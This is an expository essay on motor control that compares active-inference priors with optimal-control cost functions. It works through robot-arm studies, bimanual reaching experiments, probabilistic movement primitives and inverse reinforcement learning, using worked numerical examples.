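The first equation gives the force $F$ on the hand, which grows with the hand's distance from the target according to the stiffness $K$. The second converts this force into joint torques $T$ using the Jacobian matrix $J$, which describes how far the hand moves when each joint turns slightly. The third gives the speed $\dot q$ at which each joint turns, where $A$ measures how easily the joints yield and $\Gamma(t)$ controls the timing. The new joint angles determine the hand's new position, and the cycle repeats.

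For example, suppose a hand has to move forward 1 cm. Turning the shoulder moves it 40 cm per radian, and turning the elbow moves it 20 cm per radian. The shoulder could make the whole movement by turning 0.025 radians, the elbow could make it by turning 0.05 radians, or they could share it in any proportion. The pull on the hand produces twice as much torque at the shoulder as at the elbow. If both joints yield equally easily, the shoulder turns 0.02 radians and the elbow 0.01, moving the hand 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 cm.

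Each of these steps has a unique answer, whereas going directly from the hand's movement to the joint angles does not. The steps also take little computation. For the ten joints in one arm and the waist of the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, the three equations and the update of the hand's position take fewer than a hundred multiplications once the Jacobian is known, and each extra joint requires only a few more. Mohan and Morasso conclude that the method avoids the exponential growth that affects optimal control.

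The method still uses cost functions, though. Its developers acknowledge that their equations amount to "on-line optimization of a cost function", the distance from the hand to the target. The way movement is divided among the joints also minimises a cost. Of all the ways to move the hand 1 cm in the example, turning the shoulder 0.02 radians and the elbow 0.01 has the smallest sum of squared rotations. If the elbow yielded less easily, its rotation would count for more in this sum. Setting $A$ is therefore equivalent to choosing cost weights, and a bad choice can make the task impossible. The iCub robot could not reach a distant cylinder with both hands when its waist yielded a tenth as easily as its arms, but it succeeded when waist and arms yielded equally.

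The timing signal contains the solution to another cost problem, Flash and Hogan's minimisation of jerk, but Morasso writes that the method reproduces minimum-jerk movements "without any optimization mechanism". In that version of the model, $\Gamma = \dot s/(1-s)$, where the polynomial $s = 10\gamma^3 - 15\gamma^4 + 6\gamma^5$ is the exact solution to that problem. With a stiffness of 1, a point pulled to the target under this signal has exactly the fraction $1 - s$ of the distance left at each moment, so the smooth movement comes from a formula that already minimises jerk.

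The passive motion paradigm avoids computing the cost-to-go. The simulated hand always moves in the direction that reduces its distance from the target, regardless of what will happen later. This is usually enough for a reach across an empty table, but it would fail in the mountain car problem, where the car must first back away from its goal. Mohan and Morasso suggest that when a simulated movement fails to reach its target, the agent should divide the task into smaller steps. Choosing those steps requires planning, which their equations do not provide.

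### The simulated robot arm

In *Active inference and robot control* (2016), Pio-Lopez, Nizard and colleagues tested active inference on a simulated PR2, a robot whose arm has seven joints. The arm had to move from a fixed starting position to a point in space. The robot received signals about its joint angles and hand position, and did not have to learn how the two were related. The researchers ran 20 simulations in each of four conditions: noise in neither signal, only in the joint-angle signal, only in the hand-position signal, or in both.

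The arm reached the target accurately without noise, and less directly when either vision or the joint signals were noisy. Its summed distance from the noise-free path was 0.14 with noisy vision and 0.28 with noisy joint signals. When both were noisy, the distance was 1.22 and the arm mostly failed to reach the target. Noisy joint signals did more harm than noisy vision because the simulated reflexes respond only to errors in the joint signals.

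As Pio-Lopez and colleagues write, the robot needed no solution to an optimal control problem, but its prior was a feedback controller that they had designed by hand. One part of the controller turned each joint to point the next section of the arm towards the target. Another part bent or straightened the shoulder and elbow to keep the arm from getting stuck when fully stretched. They also chose six numerical settings to get reasonable behaviour. The robot predicted that it would move as this controller specified, and its reflexes produced the predicted movement.

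The study therefore shows that a robot with seven joints can act on a suitable prior, but its designers had already solved the degrees of freedom problem for this task. Pio-Lopez and colleagues did not compare the robot with an optimal controller or report computation times, and they left open whether active inference has advantages over other methods. They also wrote that "there is no free lunch", since the hard part of the problem has to be solved in the generative model.

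### Why inference is no easier

Friston's concession of 2011, that inference is no easier than control, cited work by Michael Littman and colleagues from 2001.

Todorov's linear version of Bellman's equation is much easier to solve than the nonlinear one, but it still has one unknown for each state, the state's desirability. The seven-joint arm with ten values per variable therefore still has $10^{14}$ unknowns. Mohan and Morasso cite the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, who similarly cautioned that learning desirabilities may be trivial for walking on a grid of streets but very complicated for shifting the posture of a body with many joints.

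Friston's mountain car agent also used a grid, with 32 values for each of its two variables. Dividing the arm's fourteen variables as finely would produce $32^{14}$ states, or about $10^{21}$. An agent that instead scored every sequence of actions by expected free energy would still have to score about 150 billion plans, even with only the car's five levels of control and 16 time steps.

Active inference controllers for arms are fast because they use approximations. They typically use Gaussian beliefs and track only an estimate of the most likely state, which they improve in small steps. This reduces an enormous table to a short list of numbers. Methods based on cost functions can use the same approximations.

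### Cheap solutions to cost problems

If the body responds linearly and the costs are quadratic, the cost-to-go is quadratic too. For example, suppose $x$ is the hand's distance from a target, an action $u$ changes it to $x + u$, and each step costs $x^2 + u^2$. At the end only the distance counts, so the cost-to-go is $x^2$. One step earlier, the agent minimises

$$x^2 + u^2 + (x+u)^2$$

The best action is $u = -0.5x$, and the cost-to-go is $1.5x^2$. One step earlier, the best action is $u = -0.6x$, and the cost-to-go is $1.6x^2$. Further back, the coefficients settle at $-0.618$ and $1.618$. The agent doesn't have to divide the distance into cells, because a single coefficient gives the cost-to-go at every distance.

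With more variables, matrices replace these numbers, and the recursion is called the Riccati equation. For the arm's fourteen variables, storing the cost-to-go takes 105 numbers instead of $10^{14}$. Each backward step needs roughly 10,000 multiplications, so a movement with 100 steps needs about a million, which take about a millisecond on a computer that does a billion per second. Doubling the number of variables would make the computation about eight times slower, while the number of grid cells would rise from $10^{14}$ to $10^{28}$.

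The agent can also do this computation before it moves. During the movement it only has to multiply its estimated state by a stored table of gains, which takes 98 multiplications at each moment for seven torques and fourteen state variables. In this case, using the cost function takes almost no computation while the agent is acting.

Real arms are nonlinear, since a muscle's force depends in a complicated way on its length and speed, and the leverage of some muscles changes by a factor of three as the joints turn. Morasso notes that only approximate methods exist for nonlinear systems, and that these have to be adapted to each task. All the simulations by Todorov and Jordan used a modified linear-quadratic model, in which noise increases with the size of the command, so their success does not show that the method works for a realistic arm. *An Extended Passive Motion Paradigm for Human-Like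 Posture and Movement Planning* cites studies in which optimal control problems were difficult to solve when an arm had redundant joints and also had to work against gravity or springs.

A common approach is to guess a trajectory, approximate the dynamics near it as linear and the cost as quadratic, solve this approximate problem, and repeat with the improved trajectory. This takes several times as long as solving the approximate problem once, and it may find a movement that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Model predictive control reduces computation by planning only a short time ahead. It finds a good sequence of actions from the current state, carries out the first, and plans again from the new state. Engineers have used it to control walking robots that replan many times a second.

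Some of these controllers simulate many random sequences of actions and average them, giving more weight to those with lower costs, as in path integral theory. They don't need derivatives or a linear model. A thousand sequences of 50 steps require 50,000 simulated steps for each decision, but the sequences are independent, so a graphics processor can simulate them in parallel.

A mountain car that planned only a few steps ahead would not discover that it should back up, unless its cost function already rewarded backing up. The argument against cost functions is correct that nobody can compute exact solutions to large nonlinear problems during a movement. But approximate solutions are often fast enough, so the argument doesn't rule out using a cost function during a movement.

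### Whether neurons could do it

A separate objection is that no neural mechanism is known. Morasso considers optimal feedback control excellent for fitting data but too complex to be biologically plausible. Mohan and Morasso point out that every step of their method is local, since each joint responds to the pull on it. They also note that researchers have implemented the method with neural networks on the iCub robot.

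A researcher who calculates an optimal movement on a computer need not believe that the brain runs the same algorithm. Todorov presents optimality as the result of evolution, development, learning and adaptation, which improve performance over different timescales. On this view, years of practice could leave a person with good feedback gains even if their brain never solved Bellman's equation. The cost function would describe what practice improves. This makes optimal control more plausible but less specific, because it no longer explains what neurons do during a reach. Franklin and Wolpert acknowledged in 2011 that rather little was known about this.

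*Embodied skillful performance* offers another reason to doubt that the brain follows detailed instructions. Experts sometimes perform worse under pressure when they consciously monitor what they are doing. But this is evidence about conscious attention, and neither feedback gains acquired through practice nor predictions about muscle lengths would have to be conscious.

### Tracking a moving target

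Fast computation is useful only if the resulting action is good enough. Baioumy, Mattamala and Hawes tested this in *Variational Inference for Predictive and Reactive Controllers* with a simulated controller that had to follow a target moving back and forth between −1 and 1 metres, either slowly (about 21 seconds per cycle) or quickly (about 6 seconds).

They first used the kind of active inference controller that earlier researchers had applied to robots. It has a belief $\mu$ about the position, and its prior says that this belief will move towards the target $\mu_d$ at the rate

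$$\dot\mu = \frac{\mu_d - \mu}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant. The controller then acts to reduce the difference between its observations and its belief. A small $\tau$ pulls the belief towards the target and produces vigorous action, but the belief is then a poor estimate of where the object is. With a very large $\tau$ the estimate is accurate, and the controller doesn't steer at all. Baioumy and colleagues call this controller reactive, because it responds only after an error has occurred.

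They compared it with a predictive controller that infers the current state, the next state and the action together. Its prior puts the next state at the target, and a forward model connects the action to that state. A third version also received a precalculated force signal. The average errors, in metres, were:

| Target | Reactive | Predictive | Predictive with force signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.175 | 0.053 | 0.0001 |
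| Fast | 0.452 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

An object that stayed at zero would have an average error of about 0.64, so on the fast target the reactive controller was not much better than doing nothing. Tuning the controller to respond faster caused growing oscillations.

The prior may explain most of this failure. An object that obeyed the equation for $\dot\mu$ perfectly would still lag behind a moving target, because the equation always moves it toward the target's current position. With $\tau$ equal to 1 second, its average error would be 0.18 on the slow target and 0.45 on the fast one, almost the same as the errors in the simulation. Baioumy and colleagues do not report the value of $\tau$ in this test, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Adding the target's velocity to the right-hand side of the equation would remove the lag from the prior. The prior would then specify a whole trajectory,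 as Friston proposed in 2011, instead of a point to which the controller is drawn.

The predictive controller did better on the fast target than on the slow one, possibly because the simulated object was a mass on a spring. If the tracking tests used the same mass and spring as the paper's earlier example, the fast target moved at the spring's natural frequency, so following it took a force of at most 0.1 newtons, compared with about 0.9 for the slow target.

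Although this controller works by inference, it resembles a model predictive controller that looks one step ahead. The free energy it minimises is mainly a weighted sum of squared errors, one of which is the distance between the next state and the target. That term is a quadratic state cost, which the controller recomputes and reduces at every time step. The force signal that further improved the controller has to come from an accurate inverse model, which gives the forces needed to follow the target.

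## Whether cost functions make an agent inflexible

Clark reports that many roboticists find explicit cost functions inflexible, but an agent can be inflexible in several ways. It might recover poorly when something pushes it off course, or fail to get around a new obstacle. It might also have trouble combining goals, or changing them during a movement.

Mohan and Morasso, whom Clark cites for this complaint, focus mostly on combining and changing goals. They argue that people who use tools in everyday tasks often need to change strategy partway through a movement and to settle for one that is good enough instead of the best. They also want the agent to mix goals of different kinds while it moves, such as a position for the hand and an angle for a steering wheel. They cite an experiment in which people seemed to choose at random among several plans for the same task, although a single cost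 function usually has only one best plan. They add that a suitable cost function is hard to write for a robot in an unstructured environment.

The complaint about pushes applies best to controllers that use a cost function to choose a movement in advance and then track it. Such a controller treats every departure from the plan as an error, even a harmless one. *An Extended Passive Motion Paradigm for Human-Like Posture and Movement Planning* supports a different approach, but it acknowledges that optimal feedback control doesn't separate planning from execution and leaves deviations alone if they don't affect the task.

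### Two coordinates that sum to 1

Suppose an agent controls two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the task is to make them sum to 1. The task cost is $(x_1+x_2-1)^2$. If a push moves the agent from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the coordinates still sum to 1, so the task cost is still zero.

A controller that tracks the point (0.5, 0.5) has the cost $(x_1-0.5)^2+(x_2-0.5)^2$, and the push raises this cost from 0 to 0.02. Suppose both controllers can make one correction, and that the sum of the squared changes is added to each controller's cost. The tracking controller moves each coordinate halfway back to 0.5, while the controller with the task cost does nothing.

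The controllers also differ when a push does affect the task. If only $x_1$ moves, by +0.1, the controller with the task cost shares the correction between both coordinates:

| Push | Controller | Correction | Error left in the sum | Task cost plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1 | Task cost | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | Tracker | −0.05, +0.05 | 0 | 0.005 |
| +0.1, 0 | Task cost | −0.033, −0.033 | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
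| +0.1, 0 | Tracker | −0.05, 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The tracker does worse after both pushes. Todorov and Jordan (2003) give a general argument for this in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*. Tracking adds terms to the cost function that the task doesn't need, and a controller that gives those terms more weight must generally do worse on the original terms.

They call the other controller's behaviour the *minimal intervention principle*: it corrects deviations from the average movement only when they interfere with the task. Unnecessary corrections take effort and can also do harm, because noise in the muscles grows with the size of the command.

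The principle follows from the formula for the best command. Let $\Delta x$ be a deviation from the average movement, and let $g$ be the gradient of the cost-to-go at the state the deviation leads to. The increase in the cost-to-go and the size of the correction are approximately

$$\Delta v \approx \Delta x^{\top} g, \qquad \text{correction} \approx \Delta x^{\top} B Z^{-1} B^{\top} g$$

where $B$ describes how commands change the state, and $Z$ combines the cost of effort with the effect of the noise that commands create. Both expressions contain the same $\Delta x$ and $g$. If $g$ is zero, the deviation costs nothing and the controller doesn't correct it. Otherwise, the controller tends to resist deviations that raise the cost-to-go and to amplify those that lower it. Todorov and Jordan also generated 100 random control problems, and found a positive correlation between the two quantities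 at every moment of the movement.

The principle also covers deviations in the middle of a movement because it uses the cost-to-go. A hand that is 2 cm off its usual path halfway to the cup needs little correction if it can still reach the cup easily from there.

### How people correct errors

Diedrichsen (2007), in *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation*, tested a task much like the two-coordinate example. Ten people made 10 cm reaches while holding a robotic device in each hand. In one condition, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, both hands moved one cursor, shown at the average of their positions, to one target. In half the trials, one of the devices pushed a hand sideways with a force proportional to that hand's upward speed.

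Only the pushed hand made corrections when there were two cursors, but with one cursor the other hand also began to compensate about 190 milliseconds after the movement started. The hands also compensated for each other's natural variation when nothing pushed them. The correlation between their final sideways positions was −0.81 with one cursor and −0.22 with two. A strong negative correlation means that when one hand ended too far to the right, the other tended to end too far to the left, which kept their average near the target.

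People might have made these corrections because they saw the shared cursor move, so Diedrichsen hid the cursors during some movements. The two conditions then differed only in what people thought they were controlling. Both hands still responded to a push in the one-cursor task, and the correlations were −0.44 and −0.18.

Diedrichsen compared these results with an optimal feedback controller. Its cost function combined the distance of each hand from its target, the speed at the end of the movement, and the squared motor commands. Diedrichsen fitted the controller to movements without a push, and the stiffness of the arm to the two-cursor data. For the one-cursor task, Diedrichsen changed only the position term, to measure the distance between the hands' average position and the target. The controller still made the same movements when nothing pushed it, but it now corrected pushes with both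 hands, by amounts close to those in the data.

In *Flexible Switching of Feedback Control Mechanisms* (2013), people did either the one-cursor or the two-cursor task on each trial. Their movement times and initial directions were similar in both tasks, but their corrections differed. Replacing one term in the cost function correctly predicted how their corrections would change, which is good evidence against the view that a cost function makes it hard to change goals. An agent with a cost function would still need to compute new feedback gains for each task, or store both sets.

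Todorov and Jordan tested the tracking theory more directly in 2002. In one experiment, people moved a hand through either five or 21 targets along much the same path. With 21 targets, the hand's position varied more than with five at the places where the five-target path had its intermediate targets, and less halfway between them. For each condition, Todorov and Jordan built a tracking controller that reproduced the average path, speed and duration. The controllers predicted more variation in the five-target condition, where people moved faster, but the predicted difference was the same all along the path, so they failed to explain why people were more precise at the five targets than between them.

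In a second experiment, eight people moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. Todorov and Jordan divided the difference between the largest and smallest variance along the middle of the path by the average variance. This ratio was 2.10 with separate targets and 1.43 with curves, so people again let their movements vary more where the task allowed it.

People don't follow the principle perfectly, though. *Parallel Specification of Visuomotor Feedback Gains during Bimanual Reaching to Independent Goals* (2017) found that people corrected more strongly when reaching for narrow targets than for wide ones, as the principle predicts. But a hand also corrected more strongly when the other hand's target was narrow, even though that was irrelevant to its own task. *How virtual and mechanical coupling impact bimanual tracking* (2022) found that most people used a hand only when that hand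 affected the cursor, but it cites earlier work in which people kept making irrelevant movements. The people in that earlier work may not have been able to tell which movements mattered.

### Priors with different widths

The trackers in Todorov and Jordan's comparison weighted every point on the path equally, which is like using a prior with the same narrow variance everywhere. A prior can instead be narrow where the task requires precision and wide elsewhere, and an agent with that prior will behave much like one that minimizes the task cost.

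In the two-coordinate example, suppose the sum has a Gaussian prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.02, and the difference $x_1-x_2$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The push of +0.1 and −0.1 leaves the sum at 1 and changes the difference to 0.2, so the surprisal rises by only 0.02. A push of +0.1 on both coordinates changes the sum to 1.2 and raises the surprisal by 50. Gaussian priors correspond to quadratic costs, so this prior is equivalent to a steep cost on the sum plus a very shallow one on the difference.

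The prior has to include the correlation between the coordinates. Each coordinate on its own has a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is about −0.999. With the same standard deviations but no correlation, the prior would allow almost any sum. If we instead made both standard deviations small, we would get the tracker again.

The task cost doesn't depend on the difference between the hands, so it corresponds to an improper prior that is flat along an infinite line. In practice, a wide Gaussian is close enough. Diedrichsen's results therefore don't show that people use costs instead of priors, because a prior with the right correlation between the hands could produce the same corrections. But the prior would need a different correlation for each task, whereas Diedrichsen's cost function predicted the change from a description of the task.

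### Probabilistic movement primitives

Robotics researchers already use priors of this kind. *Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues, 2013) represents a movement as a Gaussian distribution over trajectories. A *movement primitive* is a reusable piece of movement, such as hitting a ball, that a robot can adapt and combine with others.

The robot starts with several demonstrations of the movement. The method describes each one as a weighted sum of smooth bumps spread over time:

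$$y_t = \Phi_t^{\top} w + \text{noise}, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_w, \Sigma_w)$$

Here $y_t$ contains the positions and speeds of the joints at time $t$, $\Phi_t$ contains the heights of the bumps at that time, and $w$ contains the weights. Fitting a Gaussian to the weights gives a mean and variance for every moment of the movement, and the correlations between joints and between times. A small variance at one moment suggests that precision matters then.

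To adapt the movement to a new target, the robot conditions the distribution on reaching it. Suppose the hand's height has a mean of 20 cm halfway through a reach and 10 cm at the end. Both heights have a standard deviation of 2 cm, and their correlation is 0.8. If the cup is now on a book 3 cm thick, the robot conditions on a final height of 13 cm. The mean height halfway rises to 22.4 cm, and its standard deviation falls to 1.2 cm. Conditioning on the final height alone therefore changes the whole path.

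To combine two movement primitives, the robot multiplies their distributions and rescales the result. If one primitive puts a coordinate at 0 with standard deviation 1, and another puts it at 3 with standard deviation 0.5, the product has a mean of 2.4. Paraschos and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that played hockey. They recorded ten straight shots of different lengths and ten shots at different angles. When the two primitives were combined, the robot made only straight shots of medium length, which both sets of demonstrations allowed.

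Multiplying priors is the same as adding costs. The primitives in the numerical example correspond to the costs $x^2/2$ and $2(x-3)^2$, whose sum is also lowest at 2.4. The robot can also activate one primitive more strongly than another by raising the first one's distribution to a power, which is the same as giving its cost more weight. So neither representation has an advantage for combining goals.

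The robot also needs a controller that turns the distribution into commands. Paraschos and colleagues derive one by requiring the mean and variance after each small time step to equal those of the prior. In a simple case, where a command directly sets the speed of a coordinate and the variance stays constant, the controller returns the coordinate towards its mean at the rate

$$\frac{\text{noise variance per second}}{2 \times \text{prior variance}}$$

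times its distance from the mean. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the noise adds a variance of 0.01 per second to both the sum and the difference. The controller then removes half of an error in the sum in about 0.06 seconds, but takes more than two minutes to remove half of an error in the difference. This is close to minimal intervention.

The controller matches the prior instead of maximising log-probability under it, so it adds random noise to its commands to reproduce the variation in the demonstrations. A controller with the task cost would tolerate variation in the difference but wouldn't create any. The extra variation doesn't harm the sum, but it takes effort.

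In another test, a simulated arm with seven joints had to reach a target after passing through an intermediate point, either a quarter or three quarters of the way through the movement. The primitives for these two cases did about as well as the optimal controller that had provided the demonstrations, and multiplying them produced a movement that passed through both points. This shows that a prior can store a cost-based controller's behavior and keep its flexibility, at least for variations of the demonstrated movements.

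The prior can only capture variation that is present in the demonstrations, though. *Learning Skills from Demonstrations* (2022) points out that the variance is zero with only one demonstration, so the primitive becomes deterministic. The prior then describes a single desired trajectory, and a robot that reproduced it would only be tracking a fixed path.

### When the usual route is blocked

A new obstacle is a harder test than a push, because the agent may need a movement it has never made. In the earlier example of reaching around a milk jug, going over the jug costs 4 and going round it costs 6. If a tray now blocks the space above the jug, an agent with a cost on the end state and on effort can add the tray to its model of the world, plan again, and go round at a cost of 6, even if it has never used that route before.

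An agent with a prior over the two routes can do equally well if the prior is 0.88 for going over the jug and 0.12 for going round it. When the route over is blocked, the agent sets that route's probability to zero and divides by the remaining 0.12, which gives going round a probability of 1. It would get the same result if going round had started at 0.001. But suppose the prior came from 50 reaches that all went over the jug, and gives going round a probability of zero. The agent would then have to divide zero by zero, so it couldn't use the prior to choose a route.

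A designer could avoid this by spreading a probability of 0.01 evenly over 1,000 other paths. After the agent rules out the usual route, each of those paths has a probability of 0.001, including paths that miss the cup. To be useful, the prior must also give more probability to the better detours. The designer could do this by multiplying each path's probability by a factor that is large if the path ends at the cup. However, this factor is the exponential of minus a cost on the end state.

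Gaussian movement primitives never give a path a probability density of exactly zero, but they have a similar problem. Suppose the hand's sideways position halfway through a reach has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and a new box forces the hand to pass 5 cm to one side. The robot can condition on that point and get a smooth path through it, but the path relies on correlations from ordinary reaches, and the elbow might hit the box. *Residual Robot Learning for Object-Centric Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2022) describes conditioning on points "inside a confidence interval of the demonstrations", and a 95% interval in this example extends only about 2 cm to each side. *Phase Distribution in Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2022) shows a primitive passing through two points that would rarely occur in the same movement, and calls this conditioning on an outlier.

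Someone also has to choose the point the hand should pass through, which could be 5 cm to the left of the usual path or 5 cm to the right. If the robot fitted one Gaussian to both detours, its mean would go straight through the box. Paraschos and colleagues count it as an advantage that conditioned movements stay within the original distribution. It usually is, but not when every feasible route is outside that distribution.

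Cost functions don't guarantee flexibility either. An agent that computed its cost-to-go before the tray appeared still stores a value of 1 for the state above the jug, and will keep trying to go over the jug until it recomputes that value. A trajectory cost that penalises distance from the old path would also discourage the detour. By contrast, Friston's 2012 agent with a prior only over its final state could infer a new route once its model included the tray. The agents that adapt keep the goal separate from the usual way of reaching it, whether they represent the goal as a cost or as a prior.

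### Moving and changing goals

Recent active inference agents can also handle goals that change during a movement. Priorelli and Stoianov (2025), in *Dynamic planning in hierarchical active inference*, describe agents that estimate their own posture and, for each object, a posture that would put the hand on it. These estimates use current observations, so they change when an object moves. An *intention* $i_m(x)$ specifies a desired state based on the estimates $x$, and the agent expects its state to change at the rate

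$$\dot x = \sum_m v_m\,\big(i_m(x) - x\big)$$

where $v_m$ is the strength of intention $m$. The agent then moves to fulfil this expectation. In one simulation, an arm touches a moving ball and then follows a moving square, with a belief about touch causing the switch between intentions. In others, a four-jointed arm reaches a target while a repulsive term keeps it away from an obstacle, and a simulated human body avoids an obstacle that moves.

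If the desired states are fixed, adding intentions is another way of adding costs, although Priorelli and Stoianov say that active inference eliminates the need for cost functions in motor control. Each term in the sum of intentions points in the direction that most quickly reduces a quadratic cost, $\tfrac{1}{2}v_m$ times the squared distance to the desired state. Adding intentions therefore has the same drawbacks as adding costs. If two objects are at 2 and 6 and both intentions are equally strong, the hand settles at 4 and touches neither. The agent has to switch between the goals instead of combining them.

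Repulsive terms can also leave the agent stuck. Suppose a target 10 cm away pulls the hand with a strength equal to the distance left in centimetres, and a wide barrier at 5 cm pushes it back with a strength of 6 divided by the distance to the barrier. After the hand has moved 4 cm, the pull and the push are both 6, so it stops. To get round the barrier, it would first have to move in a direction that doesn't bring it closer to the target, as in the mountain car problem.

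For this reason, agents of this kind also need a way to plan. Priorelli and Stoianov acknowledge that their continuous models can't choose among alternative trajectories, so they add a layer that selects among separate options using expected free energy. Earlier two-layer agents usually had options that were fixed in advance. If such an agent expected an object in one of two places and someone moved it to a third, the agent would keep reaching for one of the first two. This is the blocked-route problem again, because the prior contains no option that leads to the object.

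Priorelli and Stoianov solve this problem by recalculating the options at every time step from the agent's current estimates. An option is then to reach for the ball wherever it is, rather than for a particular place. The agent also uses its own movement to infer which option it is pursuing, so moving towards the ball strengthens the intention to reach it. They argue that this prevents changes of mind that could waste an opportunity, although it could also make the agent slower to give up a goal no longer worth pursuing.

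A designer can make the same choice with a cost function. If the cost is the distance between the hand and the ball, the hand follows the ball when it moves, but if the cost is the distance to the ball's original position, the hand goes to an empty spot on the table.

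## Where the prior comes from

Clark acknowledges that if priors replace cost functions, the agent has to get the right priors from somewhere. Clark is fairly hopeful about this, because an agent that constantly predicts its own sensations is well placed to learn from experience. A prior can also come from a designer, from someone else's demonstrations, or from evolution. Whatever the source, something has to separate the good trajectories from the rest, and it is often a cost function.

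### Priors written by a designer

The simulated PR2 arm moved well because its designers had written a controller into its prior. Most active inference agents also get their preference distributions from a designer, and Torresan and colleagues tested how much the designer's choices matter.

The agents had to get from the top left corner of an empty 3 × 3 grid to the bottom right. Each agent could see which cell it was in, but it had to learn what each of its four moves did, and it kept no record of the moves it had made. It planned four moves ahead, which gives 256 possible plans, six of which reach the goal. There were ten agents of each kind, and each had 200 attempts.

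The preference distributions differed in two ways. A *hard* goal put nearly all the probability on one cell, while a *soft* goal spread it over the grid according to each cell's distance from the target. Some agents had *goal shaping*, a series of distributions, one for each time step, that marked out a path to the corner. The others had the same distribution, centred on the corner, at every step.

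| Goal | Shaping | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | Every agent succeeded from the 8th attempt onwards |
| Soft | Yes | Slower to learn, with some failures after the 17th attempt |
| Soft | No | Sharp drop around the 50th attempt, then usually at least 60% of agents succeeded |
| Hard | No | Much the same, with a smaller drop |

Without shaping, agents with soft goals were at the goal 15% of the time and agents with hard goals 14.2%. These seem to be shares of all time steps. Each attempt had five steps and the goal was four moves away, so the highest possible share was 20%. On that reading, agents with soft goals succeeded in about 75% of their attempts and agents with hard goals in about 71%, which is a small difference for ten agents of each kind.

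Shaping improved performance, but agents with shaping learned less about their environment. Those with hard goals and shaping settled on one route, while the agents without shaping eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without shaping might cope better if a path became blocked, but they didn't test this.

The agents without shaping also sometimes rated plans that fail above plans that succeed. Suppose the preference distribution gives the corner a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01. A familiar route to the corner passes through three other cells first. Each of these adds 4.61 to the risk (the KL divergence from the preferences), and the corner adds 0.08, so the total is 13.9. For a plan it has never tried, the agent assigns equal probability to all nine cells at each of the four steps. Each step adds 1.91, so the total is 7.6. The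 agent prefers the untried plan because a spread-out prediction is closer to the preference distribution than a confident prediction of the wrong cell.

An ordinary cost function wouldn't cause this problem. If the cost of each cell is its surprisal under the same preferences, the familiar route still costs 13.9, but the untried plan has an expected cost of 16.4. The difference arises because matching gives credit for entropy and maximising doesn't. Shaping also solves the problem, because a hard goal for each step reduces the risk of the approved route to 0.33.

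Torresan and colleagues compare goal shaping to *reward shaping*, in which the designer of a reinforcement learning agent adds rewards for progress. They conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, likewise describe the problem as "the same question as how to design the rewards". A designer who writes a prior is therefore still specifying a cost function, but in a different form.

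Reward shaping can also favour all the shortest routes equally. If every move towards the corner earns 1 and every move away loses 1, each of the six shortest routes earns 4. A designer could do the same with preferences by dividing the probability at each step equally among the cells that a shortest route could have reached. Each route would then have a risk of about 2.5. This might guide the agents without teaching them only one route, but Torresan and colleagues didn't test it.

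### Recovering a cost from demonstrations

Demonstrating a task is sometimes easier than describing it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer watches an agent and works out what reward function would explain its behaviour. The problem has no unique answer. For example, if every outcome had a reward of zero, any behaviour would be optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by assuming that demonstrated trajectories follow the exponential formula:

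$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-w \cdot f(\tau)}$$

Here $f(\tau)$ lists features of the trajectory, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and $w$ gives the cost of each. This is the translation from costs to probabilities, with a flat base and a temperature of 1. The method fits the weights so that the model's trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. Many distributions have these averages. The exponential one has the highest entropy among them, so it adds no preferences beyond those the averages require. The same reasoning applies to Gottwald and Braun's die with an average of 2.

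Suppose a driver can take three routes that differ only in having 0, 1 or 2 left turns, and the driver's trips average half a left turn. If left turns cost nothing, the model predicts an average of 1, so the observer raises the cost of a left turn until the predicted average falls to 0.5. This happens at a cost of 0.83, which gives the routes probabilities of 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12.

Ziebart and colleagues used the method on 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 78% and 75% for two other kinds of inverse reinforcement learning and 72% for a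 model that always chose the fastest route. The method matched at least 90% of the route in 53% of trips, and the fastest-route model did so in 43%.

The formula applies to whole trajectories, and applying it turn by turn can give different probabilities. Suppose three routes have equal costs, but two of them share a road before they fork. The formula gives each route a probability of 1/3. A model that applies the exponential at each turn, using the lowest remaining cost, gives 1/2 to the separate route and 1/4 to each of the others, although the driver has no reason to prefer the separate route.

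### Copying the demonstrations

A learner can also copy what the demonstrator does without learning a cost function. The simplest version is *behavioural cloning*, which learns the probability of each action in each situation. It needs examples of situations and the actions the demonstrator took in them, but no map, list of features or practice in the environment. By contrast, Ziebart and colleagues needed to know the road network, what each road was like and where each driver was going.

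That extra knowledge lets the learner respond to changes. If a fourth route with no left turns opens, a learner using the cost of 0.83 per left turn assigns it a probability of 0.38, the same as the best old route, while one that copies the old frequencies assigns it zero. This is the reverse of the blocked-route problem, because the unfamiliar route is now an opportunity.

Inverse reinforcement learning can also infer the wrong costs when chance affects the outcome. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential by the probabilities of the chance events, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. This is conditioning, so it treats good luck as something the demonstrator could have chosen. In the earlier example, a safe action costs 2 and a risky one costs 0 or 10 depending on a coin flip. Choosing the safe action 95% of the time is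 sensible, but an observer who used this approximation and knew the risky action's costs would infer that the safe action costs about −2.3.

A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by letting each action depend only on what the demonstrator could have known at the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular form of the method. Both versions still produce a cost function, but the designer doesn't have to write it.

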